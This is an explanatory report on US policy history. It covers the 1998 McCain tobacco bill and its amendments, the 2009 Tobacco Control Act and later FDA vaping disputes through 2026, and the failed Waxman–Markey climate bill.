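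On June 10 Gramm won a tax cut that would end the "marriage penalty" for couples earning less than $50,000. Because of this penalty, some married couples paid more income tax than they would have as two single people. His amendment also let self-employed people deduct the full cost of their health insurance. Gramm had agreed to reduce the amendment's cost from $52 billion over five years to $16 billion. A motion to kill it failed, 48–50, and the Senate then adopted it without a recorded vote (California Healthline). Conrad objected that about half the money would go to couples who paid no penalty, but a narrower Democratic plan lost 43–55. The White House said it could accept Gramm's version.

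The cap on lawyers' fees passed last. The Senate had killed a second attempt on June 11, but on June 16 it accepted a looser version from Slade Gorton, a Washington Republican. Gorton's cap allowed up to $4,000 an hour for the oldest lawsuits and $500 for future ones.

### Did the additions win votes?

Democrats forced four cloture votes during this period. ProPublica's *S.1415* gives the results, so readers can compare support for the bill before and after each major addition.

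| Date | For cloture | Against | Main addition since the previous cloture vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | 42 | 56 | |
| June 10 | 43 | 55 | Antidrug money |
| June 11 | 43 | 56 | Tax cut |
| June 17 | 57 | 42 | Cap on lawyers' fees |

The additions do not appear to have worked as killer amendments, because no Democrats who disliked them stopped voting for cloture. All 43 votes for cloture on June 11 came from Democrats, and 43 Democrats voted for it again on June 17. The only two Democrats who voted no, Wendell Ford of Kentucky and Charles Robb of Virginia, came from tobacco-growing states and had opposed cloture from the beginning. If both had voted yes on June 17, the total would have been 59, one short of the 60 needed.

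It is harder to say whether the additions gained any votes. The day after the Senate adopted the tax cut, every Republican who voted still opposed cloture, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1998). But McCain was one of them, so the vote can hardly have measured support for the bill. Democrats called these early votes partly to collect material for campaign commercials, and Republicans mostly voted with their leaders. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco-Free Kids Reacts To Senate Cloture Vote On McCain Bill* (1998) dismissed the first vote as a partisan dispute over procedure.

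Fourteen Republicans voted for cloture on June 17. Some may have wanted the tax cut or the antidrug money, and others may have favored the bill all along. A few may have voted yes because they knew the motion would fail.

The additions did not win over the people who proposed them. A week after getting the tax cut, Gramm urged the Senate to kill the bill that contained it. McCain had given Republicans the concessions they asked for without securing their votes on the final bill. They had made no pact like the one in 1990, when the negotiators promised to defend their deal against amendments.

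After the fourth cloture vote, opponents raised a budget point of order, objecting that the bill broke Congress's own spending limits. Supporters needed 60 votes to waive the limits and got 53, so the bill went back to committee. At least four senators who had voted for cloture did not vote for the waiver. The additions may have made the objection more persuasive, but the bill was already open to it before anyone amended it. On April 2 the Senate had approved a budget plan that reserved all tobacco money for Medicare, the health program for older people, so any tobacco bill that paid for something else would have needed 60 votes. McCain's bill had always paid for research, state programs and farmers.

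### Polls and the election

The bill looked likely to pass after the votes of June 9 and 10, but a week later Lott ended the debate. Time attributes the change largely to Republicans' new reading of public opinion. At their lunch on June 9, conservative senators handed out a survey by the Republican pollster Linda DiVall in which voters rejected the bill by 57 percent to 34 percent. The tobacco industry had paid for part of the survey, and the questions presented the bill unfavorably. In a confidential memo, DiVall advised party leaders that they could overwhelm the teen-smoking issue by calling the bill a giant tax increase. Another Republican poll found that 70 percent of voters thought the bill was just a way to raise revenue.

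Democratic pollsters replied that more than two-thirds of voters still wanted some tobacco bill, even if the advertisements had turned them against this one. Both sets of results could be accurate, since voters may want action against teenage smoking and still dislike a particular bill described as a tax. Republican senators had to judge whether anyone would punish them for voting no. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, who in the spring had advised Lott to pass something, now said the party could safely abandon the bill. The tobacco companies had promised to run advertisements defending Republican senators who opposed it.

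On the morning of June 17, Lott met the Republican senators to settle how to end the debate on the bill. McCain made a last appeal, saying the tax cut and the antidrug money had turned it into "a Republican bill", but they decided to kill it.

Participants disagreed about why the bill failed. Michael Moore, the Mississippi attorney general who had filed the first state lawsuit, blamed partisanship and overreaching "by everybody". The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids pointed to a strong link between senators' votes and their contributions from the industry, although companies also give to politicians who already agree with them. Gramm denied that the advertisements had mattered and said the public had never supported the bill. He also said it would have passed overwhelmingly if the Senate had voted on the first day, which suggests that the month of debate hurt the bill more than any single amendment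 did.

The election best explains the timing. The bill changed little between June 11 and June 17, but in that time Republican leaders became confident that they could defeat it with little political damage. Much of that confidence came from the loss of the industry's consent, because the companies paid for the advertisements, helped pay for DiVall's poll and offered to protect senators afterward. McCain could not easily have regained their consent, since 61 senators had refused to protect even a weakened version of what the companies wanted.

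Being labeled a tax hurt the McCain bill, but Congress had passed a 15-cent cigarette tax increase in 1997 as part of the Balanced Budget Act, a large package that both parties wanted for other reasons. The McCain bill's increase was seven times as large, and its sponsors had to defend it in a bill that was mainly about tobacco.

Even if the Senate had passed the bill, it would still have needed to pass the House. Republicans there had already said it would fail, and they were writing their own bill, which would not raise cigarette prices.

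### The Master Settlement Agreement

The next day, Democrats tried to attach the tobacco bill to a spending bill but won only 44 votes. McCain had warned on June 12, in the Congressional Record's *Progress on the Tobacco Bill*, that the lawsuits would continue if the Senate gave up. Minnesota had just settled for $6.5 billion, $2.5 billion more than it would have received under the 1997 deal, and 37 states still had claims.

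In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled. The companies agreed to pay the 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise to sell cigarettes. Because the companies accepted these limits by contract, the states avoided most of the constitutional problem that had made Congress's version depend on liability protection. The agreement ended the states' lawsuits, but individual smokers could still sue the companies.

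The agreement did not restrict many kinds of marketing. *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China*, which compares advertising rules in several countries, reports that tobacco advertising spending in the United States rose 22.3 percent in 1999, to $8.24 billion, and that spending on newspaper advertisements rose 73 percent. The agreement also contained no fines for missing a youth-smoking target and did not require the states to spend the money on health.

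A contract between states and companies also could not give a federal agency new powers. In August 1998 an appeals court ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco under existing law, and Congress did not grant it any until 2009.

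## The 2009 Tobacco Control Act and the protection of children

On March 21, 2000, the Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's ruling against the FDA, so only a new law could give the agency power to regulate tobacco. Congress passed that law, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, in 2009, and in the Act's first finding called children's tobacco use "a pediatric disease of considerable proportions". The Act's most powerful provisions, however, apply to tobacco products regardless of the user's age.

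### Why the Supreme Court ruled against FDA

FDA had claimed authority over tobacco in 1996 by arguing that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. Its rule was mostly about minors. It barred sales to anyone under 18 and made shops check the photo ID of buyers under 27. It also banned free samples and billboards near schools, and limited advertisements in magazines with many young readers to black text on a white background.

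Drug laws require a manufacturer to show that its product is safe and effective, which no cigarette could do. The Court reasoned that if those laws covered cigarettes, FDA would have to ban them, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* explains. Congress had passed other tobacco laws on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale, so the Court concluded that it could not have meant to give FDA power over them. The vote was 5–4, according to Ballotpedia's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown and Williamson Tobacco Corporation*. The majority did not dispute that tobacco was dangerous, and O'Connor (2000), in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, began by describing the thousands of premature deaths it causes each year.

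Congress therefore needed a legal test that a cigarette could pass, and drafters already had one from the failed bills of 1997 and 1998. Under this test, FDA asks whether a rule or product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", counting risks and benefits to the whole population, including people who do not use tobacco.

### The farmers' buyout of 2004

Federal quotas had long limited how much tobacco each farm could grow, which kept prices up. By 2004 many growers wanted the government to end the quotas and compensate them. Senators who wanted FDA regulation saw a chance to trade. On July 15 the Senate voted 78–15 to amend a corporate tax bill, adding FDA authority over tobacco and a $12 billion quota buyout that the tobacco industry would pay for.

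The Washington Times (2004) reported that the plan united Mitch McConnell of Kentucky with Mike DeWine, an Ohio Republican, and Edward Kennedy, since each favored at least one half of it. The plan also made a compromise possible on the tax bill, after senators had failed for weeks to agree on the procedural steps for sending it to a conference with the House.

The House had passed a smaller, government-funded buyout and had not given the FDA authority over tobacco. On October 6 the conference committee rejected the Senate's FDA amendment (Redhead and Feder, 2004, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*). It kept a buyout and, as California Healthline reported in *Conference Committee Approves Bill Without FDA Tobacco Regulation*, adopted the Senate's idea that the industry should pay. The program eventually cost the companies about $10 billion.

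McCain called the result "a complete sellout to the tobacco companies" and told the Sun Journal that the bill would never have passed the Senate without the FDA provision. He was probably exaggerating, because the Senate had passed an earlier version of the tax bill by 92–5 in May with no tobacco provisions. But supporters of regulation had helped the bill reach conference and got nothing in return.

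They could still have filibustered the final text. They gave up that threat in exchange for a promised voice vote on a separate FDA bill, according to California Healthline's *Senate Approves Corporate Tax Bill Without FDA Tobacco Regulation Provision*. The Senate passed that bill by unanimous consent on October 10, Pink Sheet's *FDA tobacco regulation burns out* reported, and the House did not take it up. Opponents could safely let it through the Senate because they expected the House to ignore it. The growers now had their money, so the sponsors could not offer it to tobacco-state senators again.

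### The bargain with Philip Morris

Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, had supported FDA regulation since 2001. It wanted predictable national standards and wanted Congress to regulate cigarettes as cigarettes, not as medical devices. Health groups wanted the FDA to have broad power. They said a weak bill would be worse than none, because companies could challenge every action in court and use regulation as a defense against lawsuits.

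Months of negotiation produced a compromise that both sides supported. FDA could order changes to ingredients and design, including large cuts in nicotine, but only Congress could ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. The Vindicator's *Senate OKs giving FDA new regulation powers* shows that these limits were already in the Senate's 2004 text, so the sponsors did not concede them at the last minute to win votes in 2009.

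In 1997 the companies had asked for far more than the 2009 law gave them. Philip Morris got no immunity from lawsuits, and states and cities kept their power to restrict tobacco sales further. The U.S. Congress's *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) lists continued sales to adults among its purposes and includes a clause denying that it sets a precedent for any other industry.

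The other large cigarette companies opposed the bill. They feared that tight limits on marketing would help Philip Morris keep its lead, since a smaller company needs advertising to win over another brand's customers. New brands would also have to pass FDA review, while established ones could stay on sale. Philip Morris still had close to half the market ten years later. That is consistent with the rivals' prediction, but it could also have happened if the law had no effect on competition.

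The Act's most awkward compromise was its exemption for menthol. The Act banned cigarettes with fruit, candy or spice flavors from September 2009 but still allowed menthol, which cools the throat and makes smoke easier for beginners to inhale. Menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of sales, and most Black smokers used them, while the banned flavors made up a tiny share. Congress asked the FDA's scientific advisers to study menthol and left the agency free to ban it later. In 2011 the advisers concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health.

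### The votes and the pension title

The House had passed a similar bill in July 2008, but the Senate never took it up. The Bush administration had opposed it, according to the 2009 update of *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, while the new Obama administration supported it. The House passed the bill again on April 2, 2009, by 298–112. The Senate passed its version on June 11 by 79–17, the House accepted that version the next day by 307–97, and Obama signed it on June 22.

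The bill probably passed by wide margins partly because the tobacco companies were divided, whereas they had fought McCain's bill together in 1998. Democrats also controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. Unlike McCain's bill, this one contained no large price increase that opponents could call a tax. User fees on manufacturers would pay for the FDA's work.

The law also has a second, unrelated division on retirement savings for federal employees, which seems to have served a budgetary purpose. If fewer people smoked, the government would collect less cigarette tax. The division added a type of account in which employees pay income tax when they contribute instead of when they retire, which brought revenue forward to offset the loss. The division was small, and legislators voted for the bill mainly because of its tobacco provisions.

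### Rules for minors and rules for everyone

Most of the Act's measures aimed at children came from FDA's 1996 rule, which Congress ordered the agency to reissue with its limits on sales and advertising. The Act also added the flavor ban. A later spending law raised the minimum age for tobacco sales to 21.

The rest of the Act applies to tobacco products whatever the smoker's age. Manufacturers must register with FDA and admit inspectors every two years. FDA can set product standards, which limit what any product of a given type may contain. Companies may not call a cigarette "light" or "mild", or claim that it is less harmful, without first giving FDA evidence. Congress included this rule because many smokers had switched to "light" brands instead of quitting, and studies had found no reduction in risk across the population.

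FDA must also review new products before companies sell them. The basic steps, most of which Duncan (2026), in *Texas Tobacco Barn v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, outlines for vaping products, are these:

1. The manufacturer checks whether its product counts as new. Products on the US market on February 15, 2007, can stay there without review.
2. A company with a new product can take a shorter route if it shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, or only a minor modification of one.
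3. Otherwise it files a full application describing the ingredients, manufacturing method, labels and health risks.
4. FDA screens the application and then reviews the science. The Act allows it 180 days.
5. FDA weighs the current users who would be better off against the nonusers who might start. It must refuse if the company has not shown that sales would be appropriate for the protection of public health.
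6. If a company sells the product anyway, FDA can ask a court to stop it or seek a fine, normally up to $15,000 per violation.

An example with invented numbers shows why the fifth step causes so much trouble. Suppose each smoker who switches to vaping avoids 8 units of harm, and each teenager who starts vaping suffers 2 units.

| | Smokers who switch | Teenagers who start | Net harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
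| Tobacco-flavored vape | 40,000 | 5,000 | 310,000 units |
| Fruit-flavored vape | 44,000 | 30,000 | 292,000 units |

The fruit-flavored vape has a net benefit, but a smaller one than the tobacco-flavored vape. More than 46,250 smokers would have to switch to it for its net benefit to be larger. The FDA does not use a formula like this, but for years it asked makers of flavored vapes for evidence that their products benefit adults more than tobacco-flavored ones do.

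Premarket review and product standards could reduce total harm more than the rules for minors, at least for the next few decades. Congress found that over 400,000 people a year died from tobacco use, and most of them had started smoking long before. A sales ban that keeps a 15-year-old from smoking today prevents deaths mainly after the middle of the century. A low-nicotine standard, or a safer product that smokers like, could help tens of millions of current smokers within a few years. But almost all new users are minors, so rules that kept tobacco from them would eventually remove most of the harm.

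The cutoff date in the first step works against this aim. It let the cigarettes that caused those deaths stay on sale without review, while manufacturers of less dangerous products that arrived later had to prove those products' value.

### The cigarette tax of 2009

Earlier the same year, Congress used children's health to pass a different measure against smoking. A law that Obama signed on February 4, 2009, expanded the Children's Health Insurance Program, which covers children whose families earn too much for Medicaid but struggle to afford private insurance. The law paid for the expansion by raising the federal cigarette tax from 39 cents a pack to $1.01.

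The increase was more than half the price rise in McCain's bill, and it passed the Senate 66–32. President George W. Bush had vetoed similar bills twice in 2007. As with the 1997 tax, the package helped because opponents had to argue against insurance for children. But the tax raises less money for insurance the more it reduces smoking.

### Warnings and advertising in court

Congress stated in the Act that the 1996 advertising limits were consistent with the First Amendment, but this statement did not bind the courts. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld most of the Act's marketing restrictions but struck down the rule limiting many advertisements to black text on a white background.

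The Act also required large picture warnings on cigarette packs. Another appeals court rejected FDA's first set of pictures in 2012. The agency issued a new set of 11 in 2020, and the companies sued again. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld a delay of that rule, which left packs with text warnings from the 1980s. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*, the court found that FDA, by creating two new warnings, had probably exceeded its narrow authority to adjust the existing ones.

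### Vaping and the premarket backlog

At first the Act covered only cigarettes, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco, but Congress let FDA extend it to other tobacco products. FDA extended it to e-cigarettes in 2016. Millions of vaping products were already on sale, and companies sent FDA over 25 million applications in 2020 and 2021, compared with about a thousand in the previous two years. *Tobacco Products*, a September 2026 audit by Congress's watchdog agency, GAO, found that reviews had taken 507 days on average since 2018. At the end of 2025, FDA still had not finished reviewing almost 132,000 of the applications from 2020 and 2021.

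FDA refused to authorize most flavored vapes because of their appeal to teenagers. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that the agency had unfairly changed its evidence requirements after companies applied. But in June 2025 the Court let retailers challenge FDA's refusals alongside manufacturers. A manufacturer based elsewhere could then sue alongside a Texas shop in the Fifth Circuit, which had often ruled against the agency.

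The Fifth Circuit has since weakened enforcement. In June 2026 it threw out a $19,192 fine against a Texas vape seller because FDA had imposed it without a jury trial. In August it ruled that FDA should have sought public comment before requiring flavored vapes to show a greater benefit than tobacco-flavored ones. Nine days earlier the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, had ruled the opposite way, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026). Neither of the Fifth Circuit's rulings removed FDA's authority over vapes, which the court has repeatedly upheld because Congress granted it explicitly.

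### Presidents and the tobacco center

The White House did more than opponents in court to hold back the menthol rule. FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in April 2022. The Biden administration put off a decision in 2024, an election year, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Days before Trump took office, FDA also proposed to cut the nicotine in cigarettes to a level too low to sustain addiction. The Act bars FDA from requiring zero nicotine, but it allowed this proposal, so the restriction limited the agency less than it first appears.

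In April 2025 the health department removed the director of FDA's tobacco center and laid off many of its staff. Industry user fees pay for the center, so these cuts saved taxpayers little. The fees had protected the center's budget from Congress, but they could not stop the executive branch from removing its employees.

FDA then loosened its policy on vaping. On May 5, 2026, it authorized four flavored e-cigarettes, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *FDA's Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026). They included the first fruit flavors. FDA later acknowledged in a memo that these had not helped smokers quit significantly more than tobacco-flavored vapes did, as Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*.

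That same month, the agency published guidelines that let companies launch some vapes and nicotine pouches before it had fully reviewed them. Some officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the guidelines only the night before (Associated Press, *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches*, 2026). Current and former officials said hundreds more products could reach the market (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up*, 2026). Pediatricians, health groups and parents sued, arguing that the FDA was ignoring the review Congress had required (Law360, *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*).

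In September 2026 two subsidiaries of Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, also sued FDA for missing the 180-day deadline. The company that had helped to secure the Act was now challenging how FDA applied it. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026), a sympathetic account in a libertarian magazine, argues that the delays keep smokers from safer products. On September 28 FDA (2026) announced that it might replace its premarket review rule, though it would keep applying the test in the statute.

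### What happened to smoking

In a federal survey, the share of high school students who had smoked in the past month dropped from 36 percent in 1997 to about 20 percent in 2009 and under 4 percent in 2021. Among adults, the smoking rate fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to under 12 percent in 2022.

It is hard to say how much of this the Act caused. Youth smoking had nearly halved before it passed, and the law applied in every state at once, which left none for comparison. Many teenagers took up vaping during the same years. FDA had used few of its strongest powers by then, so a large effect on adults seems unlikely.

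Studies of single measures are more informative. The economists Jidong Huang and Frank Chaloupka estimated that the tax increase alone reduced the number of teenage smokers by at least 220,000 by May 2009, a month before Obama signed the Act. Charles Courtemanche and two colleagues compared surveys of teenagers before and after the flavor ban. They found that fewer teenagers smoked cigarettes after the ban, but that its exemptions for menthol cigarettes and cigars offset some of the benefit, because more teenagers used those products.

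### What the focus on children did for adults

The focus on children helped Congress grant powers that extend well beyond protecting them. Legislators could vote for a law against youth smoking that also let FDA regulate the nicotine in every cigarette. Congress had never given the agency that power before, and the law's public health test does not limit it to minors.

The focus on children may then have led FDA to use those powers more narrowly. For years the agency refused to approve flavored vapes because companies had not shown enough benefit to adults to outweigh the risk to young people. Critics such as Reason say this sacrificed adult smokers to prevent teenage vaping. The criticism has some merit because smoking kills far more people than vaping, but it depends on flavors helping many smokers switch, and FDA did not find a significant advantage in its own memo on the fruit flavors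 it approved.

The menthol and nicotine proposals would both have protected teenagers as well as adults, and FDA had the legal authority to pursue them, so the youth framing cannot explain why they stalled. They threatened a much larger share of cigarette sales than the ban on candy flavors had, and they needed a president willing to accept the political consequences.

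## The Waxman–Markey climate bill of 2009

On June 26, 2009, four days after Obama signed the Tobacco Control Act, the House voted 219–212 for a bill to cut most of the country's greenhouse gas emissions by 83 percent by 2050. Two Democrats wrote it: Henry Waxman of California, who had also sponsored the tobacco bill, and Edward Markey of Massachusetts. Their party held the White House, a large House majority and, for part of the next year, 60 seats in the Senate, but the Senate never voted on the bill or any of its successors.

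### What the bill contained

The American Clean Energy and Security Act was a comprehensive bill like the 1990 amendments, and its central part used the same method, a cap on emissions with tradable allowances. Each allowance would permit one metric ton of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. The acid-rain program had covered only power plants, but by 2016 the new cap would also cover oil companies, large factories and natural gas distributors, bringing its coverage to 84.5 percent of national emissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009). The bill required emissions under the cap to fall 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050.

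Other parts of the bill regulated companies directly. Large electricity suppliers would have to meet 20 percent of demand through renewable sources and energy savings by 2020. Savings could normally count for up to a quarter of that target, but a governor could ask to raise the limit to 40 percent, which would leave only 12 percent of demand for renewables. This option was a response to complaints that the Southeast has little wind. New coal plants would eventually have to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by at least half. The bill also set efficiency rules for buildings, outdoor lights, wood stoves and hot tubs.

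In return for the cap, the bill would have taken some powers away from EPA. The agency could already regulate greenhouse gases because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covers them. The bill would have stopped EPA from using several of the Act's older programs to regulate these gases for their effect on the climate, but the agency could still have set standards for many sources outside the cap. Companies wanted to avoid complying with two systems at once, while some environmental groups thought the existing powers were too valuable to trade.

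### The alliance behind the bill

Waxman and Markey could build on a plan that companies and environmental groups had already negotiated. The U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) included the heads of more than two dozen large companies and of groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. It launched publicly in January 2007 and published its blueprint for a cap-and-trade law on January 15, 2009, five days before Obama took office.

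In *Naming the Problem*, a report on this campaign for a Harvard symposium, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) traces USCAP's strategy to the bipartisan success of the acid-rain program. Its members assumed that if business leaders endorsed a cap on carbon, some Republicans would follow. They needed those Republicans because Democrats from coal and oil states were sure to vote no. Earlier Senate bills had won 43 votes in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008, all well short of 60.

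The companies in the alliance had more bargaining power than the environmental groups. A company could negotiate good terms inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the resulting bill. The environmental groups had spent years working toward a deal and had no comparable alternative, so in Skocpol's account they kept making concessions.

### How the allowances were divided

Obama's first budget had treated cap-and-trade as a major source of revenue, which meant selling allowances. Waxman and Markey decided to give most of them away at first. Six weeks before the House vote, they published their plan, *Proposed Allowance Allocation* (Waxman and Markey, 2009), which listed three main goals: to protect consumers from higher energy prices, help industry adjust, and pay for cleaner technology. The table groups the Congressional Research Service's figures for the bill the House passed.

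| Recipient or use | 2016 | 2030 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity distributors and some generators | 35.5% | 0 | Limit rises in electricity bills and compensate coal plants |
| Natural gas distributors and heating-oil users | 10.5% | 0 | Limit rises in heating bills |
| Low-income households | 15% | 15% | Offset other energy costs |
| Rebates to households generally | 0 | 30% | Return auction revenue |
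| Factories facing foreign competition | 13.4% | 6.7% | Keep production from moving abroad |
| Oil refiners | 2.25% | 0 | Protect domestic production |
| Carmakers | 3% | 0 | Develop electric and other advanced cars |
| Carbon capture | 1.75% | 5% | Help keep coal in use with lower emissions |
| State energy programs | 7.1% | 5% | Pay for efficiency and renewable power |
| Forest protection abroad | 5% | 3% | Reduce tropical deforestation |
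| Allowances already sold in earlier years | 0 | 17% | Raise money sooner |
| Other uses | about 6.5% | about 18% | Research, job training and adaptation to climate change |

If the government had issued 5 billion allowances a year and they had traded at $15 each, even 1 percent of them would have been worth $750 million a year. The carmakers' 3 percent share would have been worth $2.25 billion a year.

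Utilities got the largest share of the allowances. The May plan gave the electricity sector 35 percent, enough to cover about 90 percent of its emissions at the time, and divided them by a formula that the utility industry had recommended. Most went to local distributors, whose rates the states regulate and who had to use the value to protect customers. A Democrat from a state that burned a lot of coal could therefore tell voters that their electric bills would not jump. The free allowances for utilities were to end by 2030, when the government would auction most allowances and return much of the money to households.

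Free allowances changed who paid but, as in 1990, did not raise the cap. They also held down electricity bills, which gave customers less reason to save power.

### Offsets and the farm deal

The bill let companies exceed the cap by buying offsets, credits for reducing or absorbing emissions somewhere the cap did not apply. A power company one ton over its allowances could pay a landowner to plant trees that would absorb a ton. Companies could use up to 2 billion tons of offsets a year, half from the United States and half from abroad. That was more than a quarter of the country's 2005 emissions, so in principle companies could have met the early caps while cutting little themselves. Analyses by EPA, the Congressional Budget Office and a consulting firm found that offsets would halve the projected price of an allowance.

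Farmers could earn money from offsets, but they did not trust the EPA to decide which practices qualified. Collin Peterson, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, threatened to oppose the bill. On the day of the vote, the bill's managers added a title that moved responsibility for farm and forest offsets to the Department of Agriculture, which farmers regarded as an ally. The title listed practices that might qualify, though the department did not have to accept them all. It also allowed temporary credits for carbon stored in soil or trees that might later release it.

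The bill would have failed if four of its supporters had voted no. Eight Republicans voted for it, and 44 Democrats voted against it despite all the concessions. An aide to Markey said it would not have passed without the White House, which helped secure the last votes.

### The Senate

Opposition grew quickly during the summer recess. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that had begun that February, sent crowds to Democrats' public meetings to shout about the climate and health bills. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the average net cost per household in 2020 would be about $175. Few voters could judge between these figures. In a May Rasmussen poll, only 24 percent said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

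John Kerry and Barbara Boxer introduced a Senate version in September. The environment committee approved it 11–1 in November, but every Republican member boycotted the vote. Kerry then worked on a compromise with Joe Lieberman, by then an independent, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican. They hoped that allowing more offshore drilling would win over senators from oil states.

In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won the Massachusetts Senate seat that Edward Kennedy had held until his death the previous August. Brown's win left the Democrats with 59 votes. On April 20 a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which made offshore drilling much harder to offer as a concession. Graham withdrew the same month and blamed the Democrats' handling of immigration, an explanation Skocpol considers a pretext. Kerry and Lieberman published their bill in May without a Republican sponsor.

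Senators also discussed a narrower plan that would cover only electric utilities. A bill from Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, would have sold all the allowances and sent most of the money to the public. Neither proposal had much organized support, and in July the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up trying to pass a climate bill.

Accounts differ on how close the Senate came to passing a bill. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, puts the Democrats a handful of votes short by that summer. Skocpol says that no version had any chance of getting close to 60 votes. Reid never held a vote, so nobody can check either claim, but the loss of Graham's support favors Skocpol's.

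### Skocpol's explanation

Skocpol rejects the two explanations she heard most often from environmental leaders, that the recession had doomed the bill and that Obama had failed to lead. Health reform faced the same recession under the same president, and its supporters complained about Obama in almost the same words, but the Affordable Care Act, which expanded health insurance, still became law in March 2010. She therefore asks what the two campaigns did differently.

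Supporters of health reform had studied their defeat of 1993–94 and concluded that they needed organized support outside Washington. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organizations, spent $47 million over two years building a national network. Its members agreed on detailed goals before Obama took office. They wanted a government-run insurance plan, but when it became clear that Congress would not pass one, they dropped that demand and kept pressing Democrats to vote for the rest of the bill. Skocpol thinks this pressure mattered most after Brown's victory, when many Democrats wanted to give up.

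Climate campaigners had more money but used it differently. USCAP negotiated the bill's details, while other groups bought advertisements about green jobs and clean energy. One of them, Clean Energy Works, started only after the House vote. It reportedly placed about 200 organizers in 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertising. The advertisements seldom explained what the bill would do for a family. Skocpol argues that this would have been hard to explain, because the bill consisted largely of deals among companies, unions and other organized groups. When those deals began to collapse in 2010, no network of local groups was pushing senators to pass something else.

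She also argues that USCAP misread the Republican Party. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress by how often they vote for environmental measures. The gap between the parties' average scores grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. Republican voters had shifted much less than their representatives, but from 2007 their doubts about climate change grew as Fox News and other conservative media attacked climate science. The Tea Party then threatened primary challenges against Republicans who compromised. John McCain, who had sponsored two of the earlier climate bills, faced such a challenge in 2010 and stopped supporting climate legislation. Business leaders could not protect Republican senators from these challenges, so a deal with business no longer won their votes.

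Skocpol's remedy was a broad movement built around a simpler policy, like the Cantwell–Collins bill. That bill was 39 pages long, compared with more than a thousand for cap-and-trade, and would have paid a family of four about $1,100 a year. She concedes that it had no realistic chance in 2010.

### Replies to Skocpol

Many participants objected to being told their strategy was wrong. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) pointed out that political analysts had also failed to foresee the Tea Party. In Grist, David Roberts agreed with Skocpol about the Republicans but thought the outcome had been less certain. He argued that the bill would have passed without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at another time, and that everyone would then be praising USCAP's cleverness.

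In his Grist reply, Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress gave Republicans and other opponents 95 percent of the blame for the bill's failure. He divided the rest among Obama, environmental groups and others, with the largest share going to Obama. Romm also believed that the bill had 51 votes in the Senate and that Obama could have forced Democrats to use budget reconciliation. Skocpol answered, also in Grist, that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 for a Republican measure ruling out reconciliation for climate legislation. She wrote that many Midwestern Democrats did not want a majority vote on a bill that divided their own supporters.

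Her comparison with health reform has a weakness, however. The Senate had already passed its health bill on December 24, 2009, with all 60 members of the Democratic caucus in favor. After losing the Massachusetts seat, Democrats could still enact health reform by having the House pass the Senate's text and then amending it through reconciliation. Local organizers may have helped persuade House Democrats to take this route, but the same pressure could not have made it available for climate legislation, because the Senate had not passed a climate bill.

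Even if Obama had put climate first, as critics say he should have, the bill would have needed Republican votes to replace those of coal-state Democrats, though it would have had more time while Democrats held 60 seats. Time quoted the former Republican senator George Voinovich on his party's approach: "If Obama was for it, we had to be against it." The magazine concluded that no climate bill could have won 60 votes in 2009, even one that returned the money it raised to taxpayers.

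The Carbon Tax Center, which campaigns for a tax on carbon, blamed the bill's failure on its supporters' attempt to hide the carbon price. A cap works largely by making fossil fuels more expensive, but supporters talked about jobs and independence from foreign oil. That let opponents present the higher prices as a secret they had uncovered. The Center wanted an open tax with no exemptions, though Republican leaders had firmly rejected one. Mike Tidwell, a climate organizer quoted by Daily Kos, said people at meetings in church basements could not follow the bill or see any direct benefit in it.

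The writer and activist Bill McKibben argued in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that a partial health law still helps the people it insures, but that after so much delay a small price on carbon might do little about global warming. On this view, the concessions needed to pass the bill could have weakened it so much that it was hardly worth passing.

### What lobbying did

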